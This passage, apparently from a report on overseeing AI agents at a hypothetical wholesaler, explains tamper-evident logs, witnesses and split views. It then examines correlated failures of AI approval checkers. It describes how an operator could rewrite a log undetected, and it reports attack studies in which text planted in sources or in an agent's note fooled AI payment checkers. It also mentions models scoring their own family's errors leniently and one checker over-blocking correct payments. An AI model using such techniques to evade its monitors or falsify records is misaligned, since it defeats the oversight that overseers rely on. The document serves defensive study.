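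A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a witness kept the tree head from when the log had two entries and a root of 122. The log now has four entries and a root of 164. The log server sends 828, and the witness combines 122 with 828 to get 164, so the first two entries must be unchanged. When the older log doesn't exactly fill one side of the tree, the proof includes a few more hashes so that the witness can rebuild both roots. According to Laurie and colleagues, a proof for n entries never needs more than log₂(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up, which is 24 for the wholesaler's first year.

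### Altering one entry

Now the administrator changes the second payment from €18,400 to €1,840. Its hash becomes 881, the hash of the first pair becomes 682 and the root becomes 844. The administrator signs the new root with the log's own key.

| Check | Result on the altered log |
|---|---|
| Signature on the new tree head | Passes |
| Root recomputed from all four entries | Passes, giving 844 |
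| Inclusion proof for €1,840 | Passes: 881 with 171 gives 682, and 682 with 828 gives 844 |
| Inclusion proof for the original €18,400 | Fails, giving 164 |
| Consistency with the two-entry tree head | Fails: 122 with 828 gives 164 |

The checks that pass use only material the administrator supplies today, while those that fail need something somebody kept from before the change, either the original payment or an old tree head.

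The toy hash is too weak for real use. The administrator could get past the last check by sending 68 in place of 828, because 3 × 122 + 7 × 68 + 2 = 844. Finding 68 takes a little school algebra, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent with SHA-256.

### Why a signature doesn't bind the operator

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved something, but the holder can sign more than one version of it. An operator that has the log's key can therefore rewrite the log and sign it again, as in the example.

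The operator could also keep both versions, showing the supplier the log with root 164 and a tax inspector the log with root 844. This is called a split view. Each reader can check the signature, request proofs and follow the log as it grows without seeing anything wrong. But if the two compare tree heads, they will find two different signed roots for the same log at the same size. The operator can't blame an outsider for forging one of them without admitting that it lost control of its key.

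In 2013 Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who audited a log to make such comparisons by exchanging tree heads, a practice called gossip, so that split views would be "promptly and publicly detectable". They left the method to a separate document. Eight years later, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledged that a log could defeat the auditing by showing different clients different views, and concluded that clients had to treat each log "as a trusted third party". They still left gossip undefined. The mathematics lets readers prove that a split view happened, but somebody has to arrange for them to compare tree heads.

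### What a witness adds

A witness does this comparing as a routine job. IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026) describes how witnesses could protect logs of what AI agents do. The IETF develops technical standards for the internet, but this is an Internet-Draft from August 2026, which its authors label "work in progress". In the draft, a witness repeats these steps:

1. **Fetch** the latest signed tree head.
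2. **Verify** the log server's signature, using a key that didn't arrive in the same response.
3. **Compare** the new tree head with the last one that the witness itself saw, by checking a consistency proof.
4. **Countersign** the log's name, size and root.

The witness then publishes its countersignature somewhere the log's operator can't write.

In the example, a witness that has stored 122 receives the root 844. The signature is valid, but the administrator can't produce a consistency proof, so the witness refuses to sign and publishes a record of the refusal. The IETF draft requires readers to treat such a log as "diverged". It also warns that careless software could count a refusal as support, because a refusal repeats the size and root it rejects and looks like a countersignature apart from the missing signature.

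A witness's first signature on a log proves very little. The witness has no earlier tree head to compare with, so it can confirm only that the log server signed this one, and a server with a rewritten log would sign its tree head too. An operator can deliberately cause this by renaming the log or deleting the witness's stored tree heads. At the wholesaler, the administrator could erase the stored tree heads on all five witness servers and collect five valid signatures on the altered log without copying any witness keys. The draft therefore uses the verdict "witnessed" only for a countersignature that asserts continuity with an earlier head and comes from a witness whose key the reader already had.

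Witnesses also make it hard to backdate records. If the wholesaler wrote a year of flattering records this week, the witnesses' signatures would show that the entries first appeared this week. In the draft's own system, log servers produce a tree head every five minutes, so an operator could backdate an entry by about five minutes without being detected.

If other people ran the servers, the wholesaler's administrator would need three dishonest witnesses to get a rewritten log past a reader who just counts signatures, because the wholesaler's rule asks for only three. That reader would miss the other two witnesses' refusals. According to the draft, a rewrite is detectable unless every witness colludes, which holds for a reader who looks at what all five witnesses published, including refusals.

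A split view is easier still, because it needs only one dishonest witness. Each version of the log needs three signatures, and there are five witnesses. The dishonest witness signs both versions, and the administrator shows one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the other two. In general, a split view needs 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses when a log requires *k* signatures from *n*. Requiring four of five would raise the number to three, but then any two absent witnesses would hold up the log. It would probably be less disruptive to have the witnesses send one another every tree head they sign. The four honest ones would then find the conflict almost immediately.

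The draft needs more testing before anyone relies on it. Its authors run the system for a community of more than 600 agents, but nobody else has yet built a working verifier from the written specification. A fault in the verifier can undo everything the hashes are meant to guarantee. Two outside reviewers examined the authors' own verifier, and within a day each had found a case where it accepted a signature using a key supplied by the record under test. The authors then found that it would accept forged proofs for logs with a claimed size of more than about 4.3 billion entries. They have published these faults and written rules against them.

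### Certificate Transparency, the deployed precedent

Web browsers have relied on Merkle-tree logs for years. When a browser connects to a site, it checks a certificate, a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to that site. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. Sigsum's *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message to developers of another transparency log, lists the attack on the authority DigiNotar among the incidents that motivated Certificate Transparency.

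Under this system, authorities submit certificates to public logs. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a commitment to add the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers reject certificates without these timestamps, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Logging doesn't establish whether a certificate is proper, but it gives the people who can judge that a chance to see it.

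Browsers guard against a dishonest log by requiring timestamps from several logs. Chrome currently requires two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days and three if it lasts longer, and at least two must have different operators. Android applies the same rule. Until April 2022, Chrome required one of the logs to be Google's own. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, attributes the older rule to a shortage of log operators in the early years. O'Brien (2022) announced the change for Google in *Chrome CT Policy Update*. He justified requiring different operators mostly on practical grounds, since one operator might have a company-wide failure or decide to stop running logs.

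The rule also makes collusion harder, though not impossible. While the Google rule was still in force, Hardenize, a web security company, pointed out that an authority and two log operators could together produce a certificate with valid timestamps that never became public. If the authority also ran one of the logs, fewer parties would have to cooperate. Most logs also ran the same software, so one serious flaw could expose several of them at once. The wholesaler would have the same problem if five different people ran its witnesses but all used the same program.

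The Chrome check also has a time limit. If a copy of the browser goes 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs, it stops enforcing the rule, so that old browsers don't reject sites that use newer logs. If a firm copied this idea for payments, an attacker could disable the check by blocking updates. The firm would do better to stop paying and call someone when its list is out of date.

#### What the logs caught

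The logs have exposed real mistakes, sometimes quickly. In September 2015, they revealed one group of improper certificates three days after the certificates were issued. Facebook's security team found two certificates that broke the company's own rules and had them revoked within hours, before anyone had used them.

Other discoveries took much longer. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet company Cloudflare, reports that an authority called Fina CA issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders in September 2025 and found no evidence of misuse. According to CyberInsider, a security researcher made the first public report, which covered three certificates then about four months old. Akamai's *Certificate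 Chaos and the Case for Automated Posture Management* blames Cloudflare's reliance on manual review of the logs, but Akamai was promoting automated management at the time.

Whatever the cause, nobody used the public evidence of the certificates for months. The wholesaler's 20,000 daily entries would be at least as easy to overlook, and fewer outsiders would have a reason to read them.

#### What went wrong with the logs

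Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal, meaning the log could not continue in service.

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| Log added certificates later than promised | 5 | 0 |
| Outage lasting several days | 5 | 3 |
| Log signed a tree head inconsistent with its history | 4 | 4 |
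| Lost data, an inconsistent entry, or a compromised key | 3 | 3 |

Ayer traced only one of the 23 to a security compromise. Most came from the way the software stored entries or added them to the tree, and two came from cosmic rays, which can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. Ayer says the designers made logs verifiable to catch malicious operators, but in practice the checks have caught innocent mistakes.

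This record is good evidence that the proofs expose damaged logs, but it provides little evidence about deliberate split views. None of the causes Ayer identified was an operator trying to deceive its readers. That might be because the system deters such attempts, nobody has had much reason to try, or the attempts went unnoticed.

The failures also matter for the wholesaler because a witness can't tell fraud from a faulty disk. It will refuse to countersign in either case, and the firm can't repair a tree head it has already signed. Cloudflare, which runs such logs, warns that even a software update can ruin one for the same reason. The wholesaler would need a second log ready and a rule requiring it to keep the broken one for investigators.

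Checks between companies failed too. Feisty Duck, a publisher of security books and newsletters, reports that a log called Sabre issued timestamps with invalid signatures for a while. These timestamps serve as receipts, and they are useful only if the recipient checks them. Some certificate authorities never did, so the bad timestamps ended up in certificates on live websites.

### Letting the recipient sign instead

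Witnesses protect an entry only after the firm has written it, but the bank would write the receipts that Figuera proposes. When the wholesaler's agent asks for a transfer, it presents an authorisation token (a signed pass) that includes the owner's public encryption key. The bank encrypts the receipt with this key, then publishes the encrypted receipt. The receipt gives the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply.

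Figuera found that creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one takes about 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes. He ran the tests on a laptop with a simulated log, so the times leave out network delays, but the cryptography clearly needs little computing time or storage. The table compares the two methods for the wholesaler, assuming a tree head every five minutes and one outside call for each action.

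| | Log with witnesses | Receipts signed by the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any action, including internal ones, but only if the firm submits it | Calls to outside services that agree to take part |
| Daily cost | 288 checks by each witness, with under 1 KB of proof per check | About 9 seconds of computing and 9 MB of receipts, shared among the services |
| Privacy | Witnesses need only sizes and hashes; an auditor needs to see the entries | Only the owner can read a receipt, but anyone can see which service signed it and which receipts share a token |

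The larger obstacle is still adoption, which Figuera puts at zero. Privacy is also incomplete, despite the encryption. A competitor that had connected a token to the wholesaler could count the firm's receipts from a particular bank, and anyone who holds the token itself can look up every receipt linked to it.

Witnesses don't stop a log's operator from leaving receipts out of query results. If the owner requests all receipts under one token, the operator could return ten out of twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, publishing each receipt in several logs, or having the log return a signed statement that its answer is complete. His current version does none of these automatically.

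Using both witnesses and receipts covers more than using either alone. Suppose the log keeper enters the €18,400 transfer as €1,840 from the start. The witnesses will countersign that entry, but the bank's receipt contains a hash of the real payment request. An examiner who has the decrypted receipt can hash the request shown in the firm's log and find that it doesn't match the hash in the receipt.

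Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a similar combination in another Internet-Draft. The user, the agent and the outside service each keep records, linked by a shared identifier. The service records the request as it arrived, even if the agent reports having sent something else. An independent party then registers the records in a transparency log. They also assert that no auditor with access to such a log can receive an inconsistent view of its history. That seems too strong for a log by itself, given what Laurie and colleagues concede about split views, but it would be fair for a log whose readers or witnesses compare tree heads.

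### Intact, but false or incomplete

Like a payment entry, an agent's memory (the notes it stores between sessions) can be unaltered but false. Under the IETF draft, the log keeps a hash of the notes so that the agent can check before its next session that nobody has edited them. A matching hash shows that the notes haven't changed, but they may have contained a planted instruction when the agent first saved them. The draft therefore recommends that agents treat their stored notes as information to reconsider and never as instructions.

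An action that nobody logs has no hash, so every proof still passes without it. Under the draft, log servers return a signed receipt when they accept an entry, and anyone holding a receipt for a missing entry can publish it as evidence. Receipts help an outside supplier more than the wholesaler's own agents, because the administrator could delete the agents' receipts. Witnesses can notice if the log stops growing for long, since each countersignature includes the log's size. The wholesaler's log should grow by about 69 entries every five minutes, so a ten-minute halt would stand out. However, one missing payment would not be noticeable, and the administrator could fill a longer gap with invented entries.

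Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, and a bank could do the same with payments. It would release the wholesaler's money only after receiving an inclusion proof and three countersignatures. Unlogged payments would then fail, but logged payments could be delayed by up to five minutes or so until the next tree head. If the wholesaler's own payment service enforced the rule instead, the administrator could switch it off.

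The same five-minute interval gives the administrator time to change entries. The administrator can change an entry without failing a consistency check until a witness has countersigned a tree head that covers it. Issuing tree heads more often shortens this period but doesn't eliminate it.

Even a prompt refusal by a witness comes after the log has been altered. It can't return the money, and it can't restore the original entry, because a hash doesn't contain the data that produced it. Restoring the entry requires a full copy of the log kept outside the administrator's control.

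Under the IETF draft, an operator with full control of an agent can still direct it at will. The draft says its design "does not prevent operator control; it removes operator deniability". This is mostly right for entries that independent witnesses have countersigned, since the operator can no longer plausibly claim that the record is unchanged. The operator can still claim that a disk failed or that an intruder had the administrator's password. Ayer's list of accidental failures would make a disk failure fairly believable, so an investigator would need other evidence to establish who changed the record and why.

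## Measuring whether the checkers fail together

Even if nobody can secretly rewrite the log, all three approvals it records may be wrong. The wholesaler's three checkers run on the same base model and read the same papers, so a fourth of the same kind might add very little, and the firm can measure how much.

### Independence on paper

IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for verification, treats independence as a property of organisations. A verifier is technically independent if its staff didn't build the system, managerially independent if it reports to someone else, and financially independent if the developer doesn't control its budget. Ghanem argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that these three conditions are a proxy for statistical independence, meaning that the verifier won't tend to miss the errors the builder makes. But when both organisations use language models, they can meet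 all three conditions and still share blind spots, most obviously by licensing the same model, but also by adapting the same base model or training on the same public text.

Ghanem breaks down what two systems might share into six dimensions. The wholesaler's checkers overlap on all of them:

| What two systems may share | At the wholesaler | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One model, so one body of training text | Ask vendors to disclose overlaps |
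| Model lineage, such as a common base model | One base model under all three | Compare their mistakes on a set of known errors |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same safety training and the same vendor tests | Have models judge work without knowing which model wrote it |
| Tools and context | The same invoice, order and file of bank details | Audit the configuration |
| Method of checking | Three language models and no fixed rules | Measure joint failures separately for each type of error |
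| What the check compares the work with | The written approval rules, which may themselves be wrong | Have whoever owns the requirement review those rules |

Buying a checker from another vendor changes the third row and perhaps part of the second. It probably doesn't change the first row, because vendors train on much of the same public material.

In software security, one family of models may write the code, defend it and attack it to look for flaws. Ghanem's larger claim, which he labels a hypothesis, is that models in these three roles will fail together. Nobody has measured this across all three roles. Researchers have so far measured shared failures only among programs that models wrote from the same specification and among models that judge other models.

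### The escape rate

Call a particular situation *x*, for example a blurred invoice from a new supplier. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the agent makes an error in that situation, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses the error if there is one. If the two mistakes are otherwise unrelated once the situation is fixed, an error escapes with probability *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). Averaging over all the situations that the firm encounters gives the escape rate, E[*bt*]. The definition of covariance then splits it into two parts:

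E[*bt*] = E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first part is the agent's average error rate multiplied by the checker's average miss rate. The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations where the agent tends to make them. Eckhardt and Lee developed this kind of model in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

Suppose nine-tenths of the wholesaler's actions are ordinary and one-tenth are hard:

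| | Ordinary (90%) | Hard (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes an error | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Checker misses an error | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Error occurs and escapes | 0.1% | 24% | 2.49% |

Multiplying the two averages, 5.8% and 10.5%, gives 0.61%. The true escape rate is 2.49%, and the covariance accounts for the difference of 1.88 percentage points. At 20,000 actions a day, 498 errors escape instead of the 122 the firm expected. The hard tenth accounts for 480 of the 498.

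Dividing the true escape rate by the rate under independence gives the coincident-failure ratio, which is about 4.1 here. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the checker fail independently. A ratio below 1 means the checker is unusually good at catching this agent's errors. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in principle when developers deliberately use different methods.

The ratio also compares two miss rates. This checker misses 42.9% of the errors the agent makes (2.49 divided by 5.8), but only 10.5% of errors planted across the same mix of situations without regard to where the agent tends to err. A firm that tested the checker only with planted errors would underestimate its miss rate by a factor of about four.

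The ratio can exceed 1 even without a shared model, because some invoices are hard for both people and software to read. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't identify the cause. A shared model could make the agent and the checker fail together more often by giving them the same idea of what a normal invoice looks like. It could also break the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated in any given situation.

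Extra checkers of the same kind help less than their average miss rates suggest. If the wholesaler used three, and any one of them could stop a payment, an error would escape only when all three missed it. Multiplying the average miss rates predicts 1.3 escapes a day. Calculating the two kinds of situation separately gives 173 a day, because three checkers that each miss 60% of hard errors will all miss the same one 21.6% of the time. The number would probably be higher still for three copies of one model, which may misread a given invoice in the same way.

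### Separately written programs

In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately developed programs failed in correlated ways. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that 27 student programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without communicating, and the experimenters ran every version on a million random inputs.

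Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs came from the same misunderstanding of the specification. Two of its conditions call for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using a different agent system often didn't change which inputs caused failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

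Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is worth using with coding agents. But the averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting worked badly on mistakes that many programs shared, and at the 95th percentile it only reduced failures from 429 to 419.

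In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to twelve models, using five languages and three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they compared the rest in pairs. About 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, rising to 72% on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size. Because some tests are harder than others, even unrelated programs would share some failures, so this measure partly reflects the difficulty effect in the escape-rate formula.

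They then measured how much majority voting improved the results. With five programs, the share of problems solved completely rose from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. The fractions were almost the same with three programs, so adding more programs didn't make up for what they had in common.

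Nogueira and colleagues also found that changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference to which tests a program failed. These results give little reason to expect that a firm can get three independent checkers by giving one model three different sets of instructions, though they are about writing programs, and approving payments may differ. The choice of model mattered much more. Failures overlapped far less for some pairs of models than for others, so it is worth testing particular pairs before buying.

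### Models that judge other models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about judging. It compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another, using questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

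Models agreed more on their mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so a firm that replaces a weak checker with two strong ones from rival vendors could get less variety than it expects. A firm that relies on vendor names could also miss a close match between two particular models. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

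This measure shows how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Unlike the coincident-failure ratio, it doesn't show how often both are wrong. That frequency is what matters for a checker that can only approve or object, and a firm has to measure it on its own work.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge scored models weaker than itself too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. Scores were often most inflated for models from the judge's own company or family. The judge also scored stronger models too low, because it couldn't recognise a right answer to a question it got wrong itself. A weak checker at the wholesaler might therefore pass its own family's errors and object to correct work by a better agent.

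Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own work self-preference. Ghanem reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognise text they have written and score it more highly than people do. The leaderboard results suggest that a model can score work too highly without recognising it. Two models that hold the same mistaken belief will approve each other's errors even if neither can tell which of them wrote the text, so hiding an agent's name from its checkers would solve only part of the problem.

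### Sets of checkers that can fail together

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. An attacker can look for inputs that defeat several checkers at once, and an average rate of joint failure doesn't show which inputs those are. In distributed computing, the study of systems in which many computers cooperate, designers handle this by listing the sets of components that might fail together, called fail-prone sets. They then choose a rule that gives the right result whichever set on the list fails. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies this method to AI checkers. An approval rule is safe if it lets no bad action through, and live if it blocks no good one.

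Imagine nine checkers, in which each of three models reads each of three sources of evidence. Suppose an attacker can fool one model whatever it reads, and can also falsify one source, which fools everyone who reads it. An attack on model A and the invoice reaches five of the nine:

| | Invoice | Firm's supplier record | Supplier's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled |
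| Model B | Fooled | Sound | Sound |
| Model C | Fooled | Sound | Sound |

If the payment is fraudulent, the five fooled checkers approve it, so the thief wins a majority vote and gets paid. If the payment is genuine, the same attack can make those five object, which leaves four approvals. A voting rule would have to reject a payment with five approvals and accept one with four, which no threshold can do. Zanolini proves that giving some checkers more weight than others doesn't help on this grid either.

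A rule that considers which checkers approved can get both cases right. It refuses a payment if one row and one column together contain all the approvers, because a single attack could have fooled them all. The rule refuses the fraud because its five approvers fit this pattern. It allows the genuine payment because its four approvers form a two-by-two block, which one row and one column can't cover.

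Such a rule exists only if no two fail-prone sets together include every checker. Suppose two sets did. The first set might approve a fraudulent payment while all the other checkers object. The same answers could come from a genuine payment if the attacker had fooled the objectors, who all belong to the second set. The rule would give the same verdict in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. On the three-by-three grid, two attacks can reach at most two rows and two columns, so at least one checker is outside both. With only two models, or only two sources, two attacks could reach every checker.

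The wholesaler's arrangement fails this condition. Its three checkers use the same model and the same evidence, so a single fail-prone set contains all of them.

### Payment checkers under attack

Zanolini, an independent researcher, tested whether real models fail in this pattern. He made up payments to fictional suppliers, each with three sources: the invoice email, the firm's own supplier record and the supplier's website. Any one of them was enough to verify the payment. He paired each source with each of four small models, which made twelve checkers. The models had up to about 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Every checker also saw the request, the proposed payment and the agent's note justifying it.

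The attacker aimed to get a fraud approved or a genuine payment blocked. It could put misleading material into one source, which only four of the twelve checkers read. It could also put persuasive text into the agent's note, which all twelve read.

He pre-registered two of his studies, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before he queried any model. In the pilot, which had 2,200 test items, he assumed one list of fail-prone sets for both of the attacker's aims. The pilot failed its own test because two of the measured sets together included all twelve checkers.

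The results showed why a single list didn't work. When an attack could reliably trick checkers into approving a fraud, those checkers all read the same falsified source. Attacks that blocked genuine payments fooled eight to ten checkers at a time, across all three sources, because the models that were easier to mislead followed the text in the agent's note. A rule has to survive one attack of each kind, on different payments, so it needs only the weaker condition that no set of wrongful approvers, combined with any set of wrongful objectors, includes every checker.

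#### Counting sources

This reading came after the data, so Zanolini pre-registered a second study with 6,560 new items. The wrongful approvers again fell into three groups, one for each source. That suggests a simple rule, which is to pay when the approving checkers have between them read at least two sources. He compared it with the best vote-counting rules that he could select on half of the attacks, then tested all of them on the other half:

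| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Best vote count, with more weight for more accurate checkers | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Any five of the twelve | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| Majority, or seven of the twelve | 57.1% | 0% |
| All twelve | 99.3% | 0% |

Most of the test payments were under attack, so these percentages are much higher than a firm should expect on an ordinary day. The comparison between rules matters more. The gap between 0.9% and 7.4% passed the pre-registered test. When Zanolini selected the rules without any attacks written for one of the four models, the gap shrank to 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In three of those four trials, it fell short of the five points he had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

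#### The attack that no rule survived

Another pre-registered test found that the condition for a safe and live rule did not hold against every attack in the study. One text, written to target the smallest model, made ten of the twelve checkers object to genuine payments. The other two, which both read the invoice, still approved, but a falsified invoice could make the same two approve a fraud. No rule can accept those two approvals in one case and refuse them in the other. The protocol had specified beforehand that this outcome would make the main result negative, and Zanolini reports it that way.

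He had also planned a version with a thirteenth checker, a fixed program that compares the payment's fields with the firm's supplier record. Persuasive text has no effect on such a program, so it kept approving the genuine payments. Together, the program and the two invoice readers provided approvals from two sources, and the condition held against every measured attack. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

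Even with this repair, an attacker who persuades every model and also falsifies the supplier record would leave the firm no way to approve a genuine payment. To keep approving genuine payments despite that attacker, the firm would need three checkers that text can't persuade, each with an independent record. If the attacker could falsify two records, the firm would need five such checkers.

#### Larger models

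Zanolini then tried Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek-V3.2 and an older Gemini model, without pre-registering the tests. All of them approved frauds only when someone had tampered with the source they were reading. They differed in how easily a note could make them block a payment. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 45% of the correct payments that the persuasive notes targeted. The closed models, whose developers don't release them for others to run, ignored those notes, though Argon once acted on a notice planted in a source.

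Those attacks were written for the small models, so the results are a weak test of the larger ones. He then had other models write texts aimed at Opus. DeepSeek's texts changed none of 640 judgements. When a small Llama model was the writer, Opus blocked 11 of 320 genuine payments. In all 11 cases, the Llama model had refused to write the attack, its refusal ended up in the invoice email, and Opus took the stray text as a sign of tampering. In a follow-up, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments with this kind of stray text, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none. A firm that buys a more capable checker can therefore introduce a new way for payments to be blocked, which it would discover only by testing.

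With the resistant models, the two-source rule did no better than several other rules that require approvals from two of three sources. Counting sources helps most when an attacker can persuade some of the checkers but not all.

#### Why the model mattered less here

In the second study, checkers that read the same source tended to fail together under attack (rank correlation 0.70). Whether they ran on the same model had almost no correlation with joint failure (0.01). The research on shared errors found instead that the choice of model mattered most. The results probably differ because accidental errors depend heavily on what a model has learned, while these attacks worked through what the checkers read. Joint errors on payments that nobody had attacked didn't predict joint failures under attack either (correlation −0.11), so a firm can't infer from everyday errors how its checkers will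 behave when someone is trying to deceive them.

The evidence comes from one synthetic task and a limited set of attacks. Zanolini also assumes that the payment request is legitimate. He adjusted the checkers' instructions before the attacks, after some checkers had approved obvious frauds. He acknowledges that this plausibly explains why persuasion never produced approvals across several sources. If an attacker found a text that made models approve frauds whatever they were reading, the two-source rule would no longer be safe.

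### Choosing the next checker

The wholesaler should judge a new checker by how many errors it would catch that the existing checks miss. Its average accuracy can be a poor guide to this. In the worked example, one checker lets 498 errors a day through. Adding a second with the same strengths and weaknesses reduces that to 289. Adding one that misses 20% of errors in both ordinary and hard situations instead reduces it to 100, although its average miss rate is nearly twice that of the other checkers.

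To measure this, someone has to find out what happened in a random sample of actions, using the bank's and the suppliers' records and without seeing the checkers' answers. At an error rate of 5.8%, about 1,725 actions would contain 100 errors and take 29 hours to review at one action a minute. The existing checker would have missed about 43 of the 100 errors, and the firm can run each candidate checker on those 43 and count how many it catches. Combined with 200 planted errors, a sample of this size would give a range of about 2.6 to 6.5 for a true ratio of 4.1. That is precise enough to show that the checker and the agent fail together, but not to choose between two similar candidates. Ghanem recommends measuring a separate ratio for each type of error, which requires a larger sample, and measuring again whenever the agent's or the checker's model changes.

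**Adding another model** mainly helps with accidental errors, such as the agent and the checkers all misreading the same layout. The firm can measure the gain by running the candidate on the 43 missed errors. It should also test whether text in the evidence can make the candidate block correct payments, because the small models and DeepSeek differed widely in this and size didn't predict it. A new model that reads the same documents as the old ones adds no protection against a falsified invoice.

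**Another evidence source** adds that protection. At present, each checker reads the invoice, the order and the file of bank details. The wholesaler could give the invoice to one checker, the firm's own records to another and the supplier's website to the third, and pay only when two approve. An attacker would then have to falsify two sources instead of one to get a fraud approved, and that count is the first measure of the gain. Records from one upstream feed count as a single source. So do records that one administrator account can edit, if the firm is worried about the administrator.

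When the evidence is split, every source has to contain enough to judge the payment. A checker that sees only a delivery note without a bank account number can't confirm where the money should go. A checker with only one source also can't notice that two documents contradict each other. The firm should therefore compare the old and new arrangements on the same errors before it switches. It can also stop showing the agent's justification to the checkers. When Zanolini hid the justification, the blocking texts lost nearly all their effect, and the rate of wrongful objections stayed within five percentage points of normal.

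A fixed rule engine compares account numbers, amounts and references, and the wording of an invoice can't change the result. If the records it checks against were correct, it would catch almost all errors in those fields. It can't read a free-form email, and a payment that matches every record might still be a duplicate. The firm can measure how much the engine helps with each type of error, and should expect a very large improvement on some types and none on others.

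The engine also helps correct payments go through when the other checkers become suspicious. Suppose the engine reads the firm's supplier record, one model reads the invoice and another reads the website, and an attacker makes the invoice and website look tampered with. If each model then independently refuses 30% of correct payments, as Opus did, the two-source rule would still let 91% through. Requiring all three approvals would let only 49% through. Zanolini concedes that if every source were a structured record with the same fields, a firm could use three rule engines and no AI checkers for this task.

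**A person** can judge what the other checkers can't, including whether the approval rules make sense. A reviewer who checks one action a minute for seven hours a day could examine only 420 of the wholesaler's 20,000 actions, so a person's time is best spent deciding the cases where the other checkers disagree and examining a sample of those where they agree. People aren't automatically independent either. In a study that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

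He expects reviewers to miss more of the machine's errors if they see its verdict before forming their own, though nobody has yet tested this with the coincident-failure ratio. The wholesaler could test it by showing half of its reviewers the checkers' answers at the start and the other half only after they have recorded a decision. If the first group misses more of the agent's errors, the firm should hide the answers from all reviewers until they have decided.

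## Adding, replacing and removing checkers

Once the wholesaler finds a better checker, someone needs the power to install it. Whoever has that power could also install a checker that approves everything, or remove one that keeps objecting, without forging a signature or altering the log. For example, if three of five witnesses must countersign, a person who can appoint witnesses can appoint three friends, whose signatures will all be valid.

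The membership list therefore needs at least as much protection as anything its members protect. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a design in which named people sign the decisions that govern AI agents. Their names and keys are kept in a registry that the software running the agents can read but not change. People can change the registry only through the same kind of signed approval. This stops a database administrator from quietly adding a name, but it doesn't protect the members from one another. At a firm where any three of five key holders can approve a change, three could replace the other two.

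### The fail-safe asymmetry

A fail-safe asymmetry is a rule that makes strengthening oversight easy and weakening it slow or hard. In its simplest form, a new checker starts work at once, while removing one takes extra approvals, a waiting period and a public record. Removal is harder because an unnecessary checker adds some expense and delay, whereas wrongly removing one may let a fraud through before anyone notices. The waiting period gives the other members time to object, and the record lets outsiders see what happened.

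Organisations can easily end up with the opposite arrangement. In the generic AI developer that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed, for example, an officer could expand a model's deployment early, but nobody had a matching role to scale it back.

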